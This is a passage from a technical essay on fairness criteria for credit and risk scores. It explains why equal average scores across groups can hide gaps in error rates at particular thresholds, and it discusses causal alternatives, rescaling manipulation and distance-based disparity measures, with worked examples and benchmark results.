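To make the stories agree numerically, Hardt and colleagues put half the population in each group. In the profiling story, the chance of a positive outcome is 1/(1 + exp(−2a)) in group a, which is 0.88 in group 1 and 0.12 in group −1. In the wealth story, W in group a is a mixture of two normal distributions with variance 1. One has mean a + 1 and weight 1/(1 + exp(−2a)), and the other has mean a − 1 and the remaining weight. Someone with wealth w then has a positive outcome with probability 1/(1 + exp(−2w)).

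Write R for the best score in either story, X + A or W. The proof that the joint distributions are the same has three steps:

- **The groups.** Each has half the population in both stories.
- **The score within each group.** In the profiling story, R is normal with mean a + 1 for people with a positive outcome and a − 1 for the rest. Their shares are 0.88 and 0.12 in group 1, and the reverse in group −1. This is exactly the mixture that defines W.
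- **The outcome given group and score.** In the profiling story, the log-odds of a positive outcome are 2a before the lender sees X, and seeing X = x adds 2x. The total is 2(x + a) = 2r for a score of r, so the probability is 1/(1 + exp(−2r)). The wealth story has the same formula by construction.

Multiplying the three parts gives the same joint distribution of group, score and outcome in both stories. The corrected score is R − A in both, so its distribution is the same too. More data of the same kind cannot help an auditor tell the stories apart, because both produce data with the same distribution. Seeing every feature's value would not help either, unless the auditor also knew what the features stood for or how they caused one another.

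GEO, thresholded equalized odds and separation are all oblivious, so each must have the same result in both stories. Auditing scores instead of decisions therefore does not solve the problem. The uncorrected score R fails all three criteria. Its average is two units higher in group 1 than in group −1 for either outcome. If the lender converts R into a probability of repayment, the average for people with a positive outcome is 0.93 in group 1 and 0.50 in group −1. For people with a negative outcome, the averages are 0.50 and 0.07. The corrected score R − A passes all three criteria, whether the correction removes a bonus for ancestry or introduces an adjustment for group membership.

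That adjustment can be large. Suppose the lender in the wealth story wants a false positive rate of 0.16 and a true positive rate of 0.84 in both groups. It must set the wealth score threshold at 1 for group 1 and at −1 for group −1. Applicants at these thresholds have an 88% chance of repaying in group 1 but a 12% chance in group −1, and few lenders could afford to approve applicants that risky.

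Hardt and colleagues defend the correction even here. They compare it to affirmative action, and argue that an imperfect score tends to depend on the group more strongly than the outcome does. In the example, the correlation with group membership is 0.83 for the score and 0.76 for the outcome. The correction moves the burden of this imperfection from the disadvantaged group to the lender, who can respond by finding better data. This argument is fair where better data exist, but in the wealth story repayment depends on wealth plus pure chance, so there may be no better data for the lender to find.

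### Replies from causal approaches

*Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues, 2017) adds the missing information about causes using causal graphs, diagrams in which arrows run from causes to effects. It defines a resolving variable as one that the protected attribute influences in a way "that we accept as non-discriminatory". A score exhibits unresolved discrimination if some path of arrows leads from the protected attribute to the score without passing through a resolving variable.

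In graduate admissions at Berkeley, women had a lower overall admission rate than men, but women had applied to more competitive departments. After adjusting for department, their admission rate was slightly higher than men's. If choice of department is a resolving variable, the path from sex through department to admission is acceptable, and only a direct path from sex to admission would count as discrimination.

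This distinguishes the two lending stories if wealth counts as a resolving variable. In the wealth story, every path from group to score runs through wealth, while the profiling lender's score also has a path through ancestry. But the graph does not determine whether wealth should count. Kilbertus and colleagues note that making the true outcome the only resolving variable gives a causal counterpart of equalized odds. Under that choice the wealth score is discriminatory too, because wealth affects the score along a path that does not pass through repayment. People who disagree about whether lenders may rely on inherited differences in wealth will therefore disagree about whether the wealth score is discriminatory, even if they agree on every arrow in the graph.

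Kilbertus and colleagues also restate the original result as a theorem that no criterion using only the joint distribution can determine in general whether the best score, or the best score satisfying equalized odds, exhibits unresolved discrimination. One might object that the example is too finely tuned to matter. Methods for inferring causes from data often assume faithfulness, meaning that variables are independent only when the structure of the graph makes them so. Under that assumption, the data would distinguish the two graphs. In the profiling story, the outcome is independent of the group given the score only because the lender weighted ancestry and financial activity in exactly the right proportion.

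They answer that designing a predictor naturally produces such violations. This is convincing, because the best score a lender could find is exactly that proportion. Once the lender has that score, knowing someone's group adds no information about repayment. A real score would only come close to the proportion, but the difference might not be detectable in a finite sample.

A further suggestion is to ask what would happen if someone changed an input. It is hard to say what changing a person's race would mean, but a proxy for race, such as a name or a language spoken at home, is easier to handle. A score R is free of proxy discrimination based on a proxy P if

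P(R | do(P = p)) = P(R | do(P = p′)) for all values p and p′,

where "do" means setting the proxy to that value by intervention rather than observing it. Deleting the proxy from the model may not be enough. Suppose the score is λ_P P + λ_X X, and each unit of P raises the feature X by β. Raising P by one unit then changes the score by λ_P + λ_X β, so the lender must keep P in the model and set λ_P = −λ_X β to cancel its indirect effect. In the profiling story, changing the recorded home language would change the score directly. An auditor allowed to submit test applications could discover this without settling every arrow in the graph.

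Zhang and Bareinboim (2018), in *Equality of Opportunity in Classification*, break a gap in error rates into parts. They begin with three classifiers that predict reoffending, one using only race, one only prior convictions, and one only a demographic feature. In their artificial population, these three features always coincide. All three classifiers have the largest possible error gap, with every non-reoffender in one group rated high-risk and none in the other.

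To separate such mechanisms, they imagine changing one thing at a time. With invented figures for the share of non-reoffenders rated high-risk, the calculation could go like this:

| Non-reoffenders | Rated high-risk | Change |
|---|---|---|
| White defendants as they are | 20% | |
| The same people, with only the race seen by the classifier changed | 25% | 5 points, direct |
| The same people, with prior convictions also as they would have been | 38% | 13 points, indirect |
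| Black defendants as they are | 45% | 7 points, spurious |

The spurious part comes from background differences, such as age, that are associated with race but not caused by it. Zhang and Bareinboim prove that parts of this kind always add up to the whole gap, for any form of classifier. The same arithmetic works with average scores instead of percentages, so it can also divide a gap in mean scores. Zhang and Bareinboim also argue that the division matters in law, because American courts require a plaintiff to show a strong causal connection between a practice and a disparity, and unequal error rates alone do not establish one.

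An auditor can observe only the 20% and the 45%. The figures in between describe hypothetical people, and estimating them requires a causal diagram and suitable data on the background differences. Someone must then decide which parts of the gap are acceptable. *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity* (2023) applies a similar decomposition to gaps in selection rates. It expresses that decision as a "business necessity" set of permitted pathways and requires the effect along any other pathway to be zero.

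Counterfactual equalized odds has a causal name but does not help with the two stories. *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (2022) explains it with college admissions. Among applicants who would graduate if admitted, every group must have the same admission rate, and likewise among those who would not graduate. The criterion addresses a different problem, which is that a college never observes whether the applicants it rejects would have graduated. If the decision has no effect on the outcome, the criterion is the same as equalized odds and cannot be used to distinguish profiling from reliance on wealth.

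Some critics would abandon equalized odds altogether. Baer, Gilbert and Wells (2019), in *Fairness criteria through the lens of directed acyclic graphical models*, call it and related criteria "ultimately misleading". That judgement seems too strong when the criterion is used to find gaps that need explaining, though it is reasonable when the criterion is used to certify fairness. The causal alternatives also have a weakness, since the same data may fit several causal graphs. Kilbertus and colleagues acknowledge that their framework assumes a valid causal graph, and *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions* (2020) makes the same point about both of their criteria. *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017) accepts strong assumptions in order to use knowledge about how attributes are related. When the assumptions are too weak to fix a single answer, partial identification gives a range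 of possible values, and *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) develops an algorithm that does this for any counterfactual probability.

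## What equal average scores imply about decisions at a threshold

Separation guarantees equal error rates at every shared threshold, but GEO does not. A group's average score is the share of its members who score above a threshold, summed over all possible thresholds. Two groups with equal averages can therefore have very different shares above a particular threshold, as long as the differences cancel out over the whole scale.

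### Averages as sums over thresholds

Take a person with a score of 0.6 and let the threshold rise steadily from 0 to 1. The person gets the positive decision until the threshold reaches 0.6 and the negative decision after that, so they pass for exactly 0.6 of the way. Write 1[r > t] for a quantity that is 1 when r is above t and 0 otherwise. Then for any score r between 0 and 1,

r = ∫₀¹ 1[r > t] dt.

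Averaging both sides over the people in group a with outcome y gives

E[R | A = a, Y = y] = ∫₀¹ P(R > t | A = a, Y = y) dt.

For y = 1, the quantity inside the integral is the true positive rate at threshold t, so the generalized true positive rate is the equally weighted average of the ordinary true positive rates at all thresholds. The same holds for false positive rates when y = 0.

Now write G_y(t) for the threshold gap, P(R > t | A = a, Y = y) − P(R > t | A = b, Y = y). Subtracting group b's version of the identity from group a's gives

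E[R | A = a, Y = y] − E[R | A = b, Y = y] = ∫₀¹ G_y(t) dt.

The mean gap is the average of the signed threshold gaps. For the invented lender's repayers, the calculation has only four parts because the rates change only at the three scores people have.

| Threshold | Group 1 true positive rate | Group 2 true positive rate | Gap | Width of range | Gap × width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
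| From 0.1 to just below 0.5 | 0.92 | 0.60 | 0.32 | 0.4 | 0.128 |
| From 0.5 to just below 0.9 | 0.72 | 0.225 | 0.495 | 0.4 | 0.198 |
| 0.9 and above | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |

The last column adds up to 0.326, which is the difference between the average scores of 0.756 and 0.43.

It follows that the mean gap can never be larger than the average absolute threshold gap. Han, Jiang and colleagues (2023) prove this in *Retiring ΔDP* for demographic parity, which compares all members of each group, and Becker and colleagues prove it for people with the same outcome. Han and colleagues also state that the threshold gap must equal the mean gap at some threshold, which is true if the scores are spread continuously but can fail if people share a few scores. For example, the lender's threshold gaps are 0, 0.32 and 0.495, and none of them equals the mean gap of 0.326.

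### Gaps in opposite directions

GEO sets the integral of G_y to zero, but G_y can still be nonzero at individual thresholds because positive gaps at some thresholds can cancel negative gaps at others.

Among people with outcome 1, everyone in group a scores 0.6, while half of group b scores 0.3 and the other half 0.9, so both groups average 0.6.

| Threshold | Group a true positive rate | Group b true positive rate | Gap |
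|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 0.95 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The gap is 0.5 for thresholds from 0.3 to 0.6 and −0.5 from 0.6 to 0.9. Each range is 0.3 wide, so they contribute 0.15 and −0.15 to the mean gap, which is therefore zero. A lender with a threshold of 0.5 turns away half of the creditworthy applicants in group b and none in group a. If it raises the threshold to 0.7, it turns away all of them in group a and still half in group b. The mean gap doesn't show which group is worse off at the lender's threshold.

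New York City's Local Law 144, passed in 2021, requires bias audits of automated tools that employers use to screen candidates. The first draft of the city's rules required auditors to compare the groups' average scores. A revised version replaced this with the share of each group scoring above the overall median. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) criticised both versions in their paper *Local Law 144*. Their examples compare all candidates, because an auditor rarely knows who would have done the job well, but the arithmetic is the same among people with a given outcome.

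In one example, both groups' scores follow normal distributions with a mean of 50, but the standard deviation is 6 in the narrow group and 14 in the wide group. At a threshold of 40, 95% of the narrow group and 76% of the wide group pass. At a threshold of 60, 5% of the narrow group and 24% of the wide group pass. The means and medians are equal, so both versions of the city's test show no difference between the groups.

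Filippi and colleagues also examined ten models from a recruitment company, which had scored 77,460 candidates from 0 to 100 and used 50 as its threshold. American employers often apply a four-fifths rule, under which each group's rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's. Under one model, black candidates' average score was 84% of the highest group's, which would pass, but their rate of scoring at least 50 was only 70% of the highest group's. For candidates of two or more ethnicities, the figures were 89% and 75%. The example shows how much milder a disparity can look when an auditor measures it in average scores, although it is not a case of exact cancellation because the averages were not equal.

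### How large the gap can be

The worst cases occur when a group's average is close to the threshold. Suppose only scores above 0.50 qualify. Among people with outcome 1, everyone in group a scores 0.51, while in group b 98% score 0.50 and 2% score 1.00. Both groups average 0.51, since 0.98 × 0.50 + 0.02 × 1.00 = 0.51, but the true positive rate is 100% in group a and 2% in group b.

No example with these averages and this threshold could be more extreme. Suppose a group has average score m, and a share q of it scores above t. Those people score at most 1 and the rest score at most t, so m ≤ q + (1 − q)t. Rearranging gives

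q ≥ (m − t) / (1 − t),

which is 0.01 / 0.50 = 2% here. When the common average m is above the threshold, the largest gap that GEO allows is therefore 1 − (m − t)/(1 − t), or (1 − m)/(1 − t). When m is at or below the threshold, the people above t contribute more than qt to the average, so q is less than m/t. The other group may have nobody above the threshold, and the gap can be anything up to, but not including, m/t.

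These limits are tight when the score is very accurate. If repayers average 0.9 in both groups and defaulters average 0.1, neither error rate can differ between the groups by more than 0.2 at a threshold of 0.5. The limit is small mainly because the averages are far from the threshold, and it matters little that they are equal. If repayers averaged 0.90 in one group and 0.88 in the other, the gap in their error rates would still be at most 0.24. If repayers average 0.7 in both groups, the gap can be as large as 0.6.

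The 98-to-2 split is also fragile, because everyone in both groups would pass if the lender approved applicants at exactly 0.50 as well. Still, training an algorithm to equalize averages can favor similar results. Lohaus, Perrot and von Luxburg (2020), in *Too Relaxed to Be Fair*, studied classifiers trained under constraints on average scores. Flexible models tended to meet the constraint by changing the scores of a few selected people, which moves the average a good deal but changes few decisions. With the most flexible models, tightening the constraint had no effect on the gap in decisions. The scores in that work have no upper or lower limit, so one extreme score can offset any number of others, and the bounds above do not apply.

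Han and colleagues give an example of the same pattern. Five people in one group score 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.9, and six people in the other all score 0.5. Both groups average 0.5, but a threshold of 0.45 passes one person in the first group and everyone in the second. They also trained a model on census data to predict high income while penalising the difference between men's and women's average scores. The penalty cut that difference from 25.9 to 1.3 percentage points but left most of the gap in decisions. The difference between the shares of men and women predicted to have a high income fell from 21.8 to 15.6 points. This experiment again used demographic parity, so it does not measure how GEO would perform.

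Lohaus and colleagues point out a simpler problem, which is that adding the same constant to every score can change the decisions without changing the mean gap. In the main example, subtracting 0.15 from every score gives group a a score of 0.45 and group b scores of 0.15 and 0.75. With the threshold still at 0.5, group a's true positive rate falls from 1 to 0 while group b's stays at 0.5, and the averages are still equal. A constraint on averages does not depend on the threshold, so it cannot guarantee equal true positive rates at any particular one.

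### Equal decisions with unequal averages

Equal rates at one threshold also don't imply equal average scores. If everyone with outcome 1 scores 0.9 in group a and 0.55 in group b, all of them pass a threshold of 0.5. The true positive rate is then 1 in both groups, but their mean scores differ by 0.35. In the identity, the threshold gap is 1 between 0.55 and 0.9 and zero everywhere else, so a lender that only uses a threshold of 0.5 won't observe it.

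The mean gap can be larger still. Suppose a share q of both groups passes threshold t. Group a's average is highest when those who pass score 1 and the others score t. Group b's is lowest when those who pass score barely above t and the others score 0. The mean gap is then almost

q + (1 − q)t − qt = q(1 − t) + (1 − q)t.

At a threshold of 0.5, this comes to 0.5 for every value of q, so groups with equal true positive rates can still differ in mean score by up to half the scale. If everybody passes a threshold of 0.82, the mean gap must be below 0.18, since all the scores lie between 0.82 and 1.

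Whether such a gap matters depends on what else the lender does with the scores. If it also sets interest rates by score, people in group b pay more for the same repayment record. If it raises the threshold to 0.6, no one in group b gets a loan. Medina-Olivares, Lessmann and Crook (2026) note that lenders' thresholds may vary with the product, the portfolio and the state of the economy, so their method for building credit models, *FINDR*, constrains the distribution of scores during training. They observe that a correction tied to one threshold does not make the underlying distributions similar, and that equal average predictions can hide differences in spread and in the extremes.

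*Wasserstein Fair Classification* (Jiang, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2019) also points out that demographic parity at one threshold need not hold at another. Han and colleagues illustrate this with four people. One group scores 0.35 and 0.55, and the other scores 0.45 and 0.65. Half of each group passes at a threshold of 0.5, but at 0.6 nobody in the first group passes and half of the second group does. They give this difference in pass rates as 0.67, but it is 0.5. The groups' mean scores differ by 0.10 whatever the threshold.

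### Conditions under which equal averages suffice

Gaps can cancel only if they go in both directions, so equal averages do imply equal decisions if something rules out one direction. Three conditions do this, and each has to hold separately among people with outcome 1 and among people with outcome 0.

In the case described earlier, everyone in both groups scores either u or v, with v the higher. The difference between the groups' average scores is (v − u) times the difference between the shares of each group that score v. If the averages are equal, those shares are equal too, and so are the groups' rates at every threshold. The main example involves three scores, so this result doesn't apply to it.

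Suppose the two groups' score distributions differ only by a shift, so that group b's distribution is group a's with a constant c added to every score. Group b's average is then c higher, so if the averages are equal, c is zero and the distributions are identical. In the normal example in the previous section, bonuses and penalties moved whole groups up or down without changing the spread, so equal averages would guarantee that the same share of each group falls above any threshold. Equal averages do not guarantee this in Filippi and colleagues' example, where the distributions differ only in spread.

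**One group at least as high at every quantile.** Line up the people in each group from the lowest score to the highest, and compare them position by position: the median person with the median person, the person a tenth of the way up with their counterpart, and so on. Write Q_a(p) for the score at position p in group a, where p runs from 0 to 1. The average score is the average over positions, so

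E[R | A = a, Y = y] − E[R | A = b, Y = y] = ∫₀¹ (Q_a(p) − Q_b(p)) dp.

If group a's score is at least as high as the other group's at every position, the difference inside the integral is never negative. The integral can then be zero only if the difference is zero at every position, apart from isolated points that do not affect the distributions. The groups therefore have the same score distribution, and every threshold gap is zero. The other two conditions are special cases of this one, because a shift moves every position in the same direction, and with two shared scores the group with more people at v scores at least as high at every position.

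Some real scores satisfy the quantile condition. Becker and colleagues divided the total threshold gap for each score into the part that favours one group and the part that favours the other. For COMPAS, the gaps in both true and false positive rates went entirely against black defendants, so the mean gap reflects the full disparity. They also trained a credit model on German data without the borrower's sex as an input. About 93% of its total gap in true positive rates favoured women and 7% favoured men, and for false positive rates the split was 62% to 38%. With only 1,000 borrowers, chance could easily explain these small gaps. Still, removing a protected attribute plausibly turns a one-sided disparity into a two-sided one, the kind that an average conceals.

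An auditor who wants to rely on the quantile condition has to know that it holds, which usually means looking at the whole distribution of scores. At that point the auditor can simply compute the threshold gaps. Lohaus and colleagues raise the same objection to another condition, from earlier work by Donini and colleagues, that compares scores with the decisions they lead to. In the notation used here it rests on the identity

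threshold gap = mean gap + (E[Ŷ − R | A = a, Y = y] − E[Ŷ − R | A = b, Y = y]),

where Ŷ is the decision, 1 or 0. Equal averages give equal decisions if turning scores into decisions adds the same amount, on average, in both groups. In the main example with a threshold of 0.5, it adds 0.4 in group a, where scores of 0.6 become 1, and takes away 0.1 in group b. The difference of 0.5 is the whole threshold gap. Anyone able to calculate these amounts already has the decisions, so the condition is more useful for explaining a gap than for predicting one.

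Real audits also never find a mean gap of exactly zero, and an approximate version of GEO is much weaker, even when the quantile condition holds. If everyone in group a scores 0.51 and everyone in group b scores 0.50, the mean gap is only 0.01, but the true positive rates at a threshold of 0.50 are 1 and 0. A small mean gap does limit how many thresholds can have a large gap. If all the threshold gaps have the same sign and average ε, then a gap of δ or more can occur on at most a fraction ε/δ of the scale. With a mean gap of 0.01, gaps of 0.1 or more can cover at most a tenth of all thresholds, although the lender's threshold may be one of them. The risk is smaller when both groups have only the same two possible scores, u and v, with u < v, because the gap at any threshold between them is exactly ε/(v − u). For scores of 0.1 and 0.9, a mean gap of 0.01 means a threshold gap of 0.0125.

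### Different thresholds for true and false positives

When scores are spread continuously, GEO guarantees that, for each outcome, there is a threshold at which the groups' rates are equal and strictly between 0 and 1. This is immediate if the groups' distributions are identical. If they differ, the gap between their rates must be positive at some thresholds and negative at others, because it averages zero. The gap changes continuously, so it must be zero somewhere in between. The rates cannot both be 1 there, since they would then be 1 at every lower threshold too, with no gap at any of them. Similarly, they cannot both be 0.

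The identity applies to repayers and defaulters separately, so it involves two functions, G_1 and G_0. Equalized odds requires both rates to match at a single threshold, but GEO does not require the two crossings to occur at the same threshold. In a hypothetical example with normally distributed scores, repayers average 60 points in both groups and defaulters average 40, so GEO holds exactly. For both outcomes, the standard deviation is 5 points in group a and 15 in group b.

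| Threshold | True positive rate, a | True positive rate, b | False positive rate, a | False positive rate, b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 50 | 0.98 | 0.75 | 0.02 | 0.25 |
| 60 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.09 |

The two groups' true positive rates are equal only at a threshold of 60, and their false positive rates only at 40, so no threshold satisfies equalized odds. At 50, the natural choice, the false positive and false negative rates are each 23 percentage points higher in group b. The score is less accurate for group b, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.83, compared with 0.998 for group a. An audit of average scores would miss this difference, which is a serious weakness when the likely problem is poor data on one group.

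If scores take only a few values, even the separate crossings may not exist. In the main example, the gap between the rates jumps from 0.5 to −0.5 at a threshold of 0.6, and the rates are equal only at thresholds that everybody or nobody passes.

### Dependence on the scale

Squaring every score can break GEO without changing the ranking. In the main example, both groups average 0.6. Squaring turns group a's 0.6 into 0.36 and group b's 0.3 and 0.9 into 0.09 and 0.81, so the averages become 0.36 and 0.45, a disparity in favour of group b. Taking square roots of the original scores instead gives averages of 0.775 for group a and 0.748 for group b, a disparity in favour of group a.

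The identity explains why. Let T be an increasing, smooth function that converts the old scale to a new one. The new mean gap is

E[T(R) | A = a, Y = y] − E[T(R) | A = b, Y = y] = ∫₀¹ T′(t) G_y(t) dt,

where T′(t) is the slope of T at t. The threshold gaps themselves are the same as before, but a change of scale gives more weight to the thresholds where T is steep and less to those where it is flat. Squaring has slope 2t, so it gives more weight to the high thresholds, where group b does better.

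Becker and colleagues warn that a developer could exploit this by stretching the parts of the scale where disparities are small and squeezing the parts where they are large. The invented lender could relabel its scores of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 as 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52. The mean gap among repayers would fall from 0.326 to 0.008, well within a tolerance of 0.05. If the lender also moved its threshold from 0.4 to 0.505, the true positive rates would still be 0.92 and 0.60. Dividing the mean gap by the range of scores in use would reveal the manipulation, since 0.008 is about 41% of a range of 0.02. A calibration check would too, because 90% of the people relabelled 0.52 repay. But a disparity with gaps in both directions can disappear completely. For example, a developer who started with scores of 0.36, 0.09 and 0.81 could take their square roots and report a mean gap of exactly zero.

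An innocent choice of scale can also affect an audit. A logistic regression produces log-odds, which its developer may convert into probabilities, and Becker and colleagues point out that people are likely to be treated the same either way. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* compared audits of equal opportunity on the two scales. For two models that met the criterion, audits of probabilities usually reached a favourable verdict, after an average of 1,060 people for one model and 550 for the other. Audits of log-odds often reached no verdict within the available budget, probably because log-odds are unbounded, which makes their averages harder to estimate.

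Han and colleagues conclude that a sound fairness measure should give the same result on any such scale. This requirement is reasonable for points, but less so for probabilities that determine interest rates, because the size of a score difference then affects what borrowers pay.

A score satisfies GEO under every increasing transformation if and only if it satisfies separation. Separation implies GEO under all these transformations because it makes the average of any function of the score the same in every group.

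For the other direction, suppose GEO holds on the original scale but separation fails. Then for some outcome y and some pair of groups, there is a threshold s where the gap G_y(s) equals some nonzero δ, and we can label the groups so that δ is positive. The share of people above a threshold does not jump as the threshold rises from s, because anyone above s is also above any threshold close enough to s. The gap therefore stays above δ/2 for all thresholds from s to s + h, for some h > 0.

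Now stretch the scale on that interval only. Let T have slope 2 between s and s + h and slope 1 everywhere else. This is an increasing transformation, so it preserves the ranking. The new mean gap is

∫₀¹ G_y(t) dt + ∫ₛˢ⁺ʰ G_y(t) dt.

The first integral is zero because GEO holds on the original scale. The second is greater than hδ/2, so the new mean gap is positive and GEO fails on the new scale. The new scores run from 0 to 1 + h, but dividing them by 1 + h returns them to the range 0 to 1 and keeps the gap positive. GEO therefore holds after every increasing transformation only if all the threshold gaps are zero, which is separation.

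In the main example, doubling the slope between 0.3 and 0.6 changes the scores of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 to 0.3, 0.9 and 1.2. Group a now averages 0.9 and group b averages 0.75. Dividing by 1.3 makes these averages 0.69 and 0.58.

If a score has k possible values, an auditor can check separation using only k − 1 scales. Separation holds if, for each outcome, the groups have equal averages of R, R² and so on up to Rᵏ⁻¹. For a three-valued score like the lender's, the auditor only needs to compare the average score and the average squared score. A credit score with 551 values would need 550 such comparisons, the same as the number of thresholds.

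## Measuring disparity across many thresholds

A credit score with 550 thresholds has 550 gaps between two groups for each outcome, and few readers of an audit want to see them all. The mean gap summarizes them, but gaps in opposite directions cancel. The simplest remedy is to drop the signs before averaging. For a score between 0 and 1, the average absolute threshold gap is

∫₀¹ |G_y(t)| dt,

where G_y(t) is, as before, the difference between the two groups' shares above t among people with outcome y. On a longer scale, one divides the integral by the length of the scale.

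In the main example, group a's repayers all score 0.6, and group b's score 0.3 or 0.9. The gap is 0.5 in one direction or the other at every threshold between 0.3 and 0.9, and zero elsewhere. The average absolute gap is therefore 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30, although the mean gap is zero.

### From the mean gap to the largest gap

The average absolute gap always lies between two other summaries:

|∫₀¹ G_y(t) dt| ≤ ∫₀¹ |G_y(t)| dt ≤ max |G_y(t)|.

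The left term is the size of the mean gap, which cannot exceed the middle term because gaps with opposite signs cancel when averaged. The right term is the largest gap at any threshold, which statisticians call the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance. The middle term cannot exceed it because an average is never larger than the largest value that goes into it.

| People with outcome 1 | Mean gap | Average absolute gap | Largest gap |
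|---|---|---|---|
| Group a at 0.6, group b at 0.3 and 0.9 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.5 |
| The invented lender's repayers | 0.326 | 0.326 | 0.495 |
| Group a at 0.51, group b 98% at 0.50 and 2% at 1.00 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.98 |

The first two columns agree for the lender because group 1 does at least as well at every threshold. The last row shows that the average absolute gap, in the middle column, can be small even when the gap at some thresholds is large. At a threshold of 0.50, all of group a and almost none of group b get the positive decision, yet the average absolute gap is only 0.02 because the large gap covers one hundredth of the scale. If the average absolute gap is ε, gaps of δ or more can occupy at most a fraction ε/δ of the thresholds. The corresponding limit for the mean gap holds only when all the gaps have the same sign.

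The score satisfies separation if either the average absolute gap or the largest gap is zero for both outcomes. A zero average is enough because a gap at any one threshold would extend over a short range above it and make the average positive. However, Smola and Smola (2026) prove in *The Pokémon Theorem* that equal error rates at finitely many thresholds do not guarantee separation when the score can take infinitely many values.

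### How far the scores would have to move

Becker and colleagues prove that the average absolute gap equals the Wasserstein-1 distance between the score distributions of the two groups' repayers, divided by the length of the scale. This distance, also known as the earth mover's distance, is the smallest average change to the scores of group b's repayers that would make their distribution match that of group a's repayers.

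To see why, suppose the groups' shares above a threshold t differ by |G_y(t)|. At least that share of group b has to cross t to close the gap. Someone whose score goes from 0.3 to 0.6 moves 0.3 and crosses every threshold in between, so integrating the share of the group that crosses t over all thresholds gives the average movement, which is therefore at least ∫ |G_y(t)| dt.

Moving people in rank order achieves this minimum. The lowest scorer in group b gets the lowest score in group a, the median scorer gets the median score, and so on. Two people who crossed the same threshold in opposite directions would have to change places in the ranking, so no crossing is wasted. With Q_a(p) as the score at position p in group a, the distance is

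W₁ = ∫₀¹ |Q_a(p) − Q_b(p)| dp.

In the main example, the lower half of group b moves up by 0.3 and the upper half moves down by 0.3, which gives 0.30 again. On a credit scale from 300 to 850, an average absolute gap of 0.10 means one group's scores would have to move by 55 points on average.

Jiang and colleagues had already averaged demographic parity disparities over uniformly drawn thresholds. Han and colleagues use the same measure and add a second, the area between the two groups' density curves. The second measure responds to differences that hardly affect any decision. Becker and colleagues give the example of one group with scores spread evenly from 0 to 1 and another whose density is 1 + sin(2πkx), which has k peaks. With ten peaks, the area between the densities is 0.64, but the absolute gap in positive rates averages 0.016 across thresholds and is 0.03 at its largest.

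Densities are also hard to estimate. Almajed, Tabar and Najafirad (2025), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of the Sensitivity of Density-Ratio Estimation Based Fairness Measurement*, used several methods of estimating density ratios to rank 22 models of continuous outcomes, such as insurance costs, by how far they departed from separation. The rankings from ordinary logistic regression and from a more flexible version of it had correlations of 0.39, −0.07 and −0.02 on three datasets, so the choice of estimator could change which model looked fairer.

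### Weighting thresholds by people

The average so far treats every stretch of the scale as equally important, even if nobody scores there. Becker and colleagues' alternative weights each threshold by the number of people who score at it:

∫ |G_y(t)| f(t) dt,

where f is the density of scores in the whole population, with both groups and both outcomes included. This is the gap to expect if one picks a person at random and approves everyone who ranks higher. An increasing transformation changes neither the ranking nor who is above that person, so the result stays the same. It is also a Wasserstein-1 distance, measured in percentile ranks instead of points.

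For the invented lender, 240 of the 400 applicants score 0.1, 70 score 0.5 and 90 score 0.9. Thresholds at these scores produce true positive rate gaps of 0.32, 0.495 and 0, so the rank-based gap is

0.6 × 0.32 + 0.175 × 0.495 + 0.225 × 0 ≈ 0.28.

Relabelling the scores as 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52 shrank the mean gap to 0.008 but leaves this figure unchanged. However, the figure is sensitive to ties, and would be 0.17 if the lender also approved people who score exactly at the threshold. The rank-based measure therefore suits finely graded scores better than scores with only a few values.

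The weights also depend on who applies. If 400 more defaulters with scores of 0.1 joined the pool, the gap among repayers would rise from 0.28 to 0.30, even though no repayer's score had changed. And the thresholds used by a lender that approves only the top few percent of applicants get very little weight.

In both versions, the average absolute gap can be split as before into a part from gaps that favour one group and a part from gaps that favour the other. The difference between the parts is the mean gap, measured in ranks for the rank-based version. In the main example, each part is 0.15. Reporting the parts separately takes no extra work and preserves the direction of the disparity, which the absolute value removes.

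### Results on benchmark data

Becker and colleagues' German credit model shows why the split is useful. With the borrower's sex as an input, the rank-based gaps were 0.083 in true positive rates and 0.092 in false positive rates, almost entirely to women's disadvantage. Without it, the gaps fell to 0.048 and 0.025 and went in both directions. The gaps in false positive rates largely cancelled, so the difference in average rank was only about 0.006, a quarter of the average absolute gap.

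The census income data, which cover 32,561 people, gave clearer results. Becker and colleagues compared two logistic regressions with XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees.

| Disparity between men and women | Logistic regression | Logistic regression without sex | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positive rates, thresholds weighted equally | 0.161 | 0.104 | 0.087 |
| True positive rates, weighted by people | 0.107 | 0.069 | 0.057 |
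| False positive rates, thresholds weighted equally | 0.118 | 0.098 | 0.101 |
| False positive rates, weighted by people | 0.164 | 0.121 | 0.143 |
| Area between the groups' ROC curves | 0.050 | 0.051 | 0.033 |

For the first model, the gap in true positive rates is larger if thresholds count equally, and the gap in false positive rates is larger if people count equally. Most people in these data have low scores, so counting people equally gives more weight to low thresholds, where many false positives occur. Neither weighting is wrong, but an auditor who reports only one determines which kind of error appears to have the larger disparity.

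At least 99% of each gap in error rates disadvantaged women, so the mean gap would have been almost as informative here as the average absolute gap. Leaving sex out of the regression cut the gap in true positive rates by about a third and barely affected accuracy. XGBoost was the most accurate model and had the smallest gap in true positive rates, but the regression without sex had the smallest gap in false positive rates.

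All three authors work for SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, which supplies scores to lenders that make their own decisions. A bureau has an obvious interest in how people measure disparity in scores. That interest doesn't affect the theorems, and the code is public, but it is a reason to be more cautious about their advice against fixed limits for deciding whether a model is fair. The advice is sensible in that a large gap may have an acceptable explanation, but without fixed limits a bureau can never fail a fairness test.

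### ROC curves within and across groups

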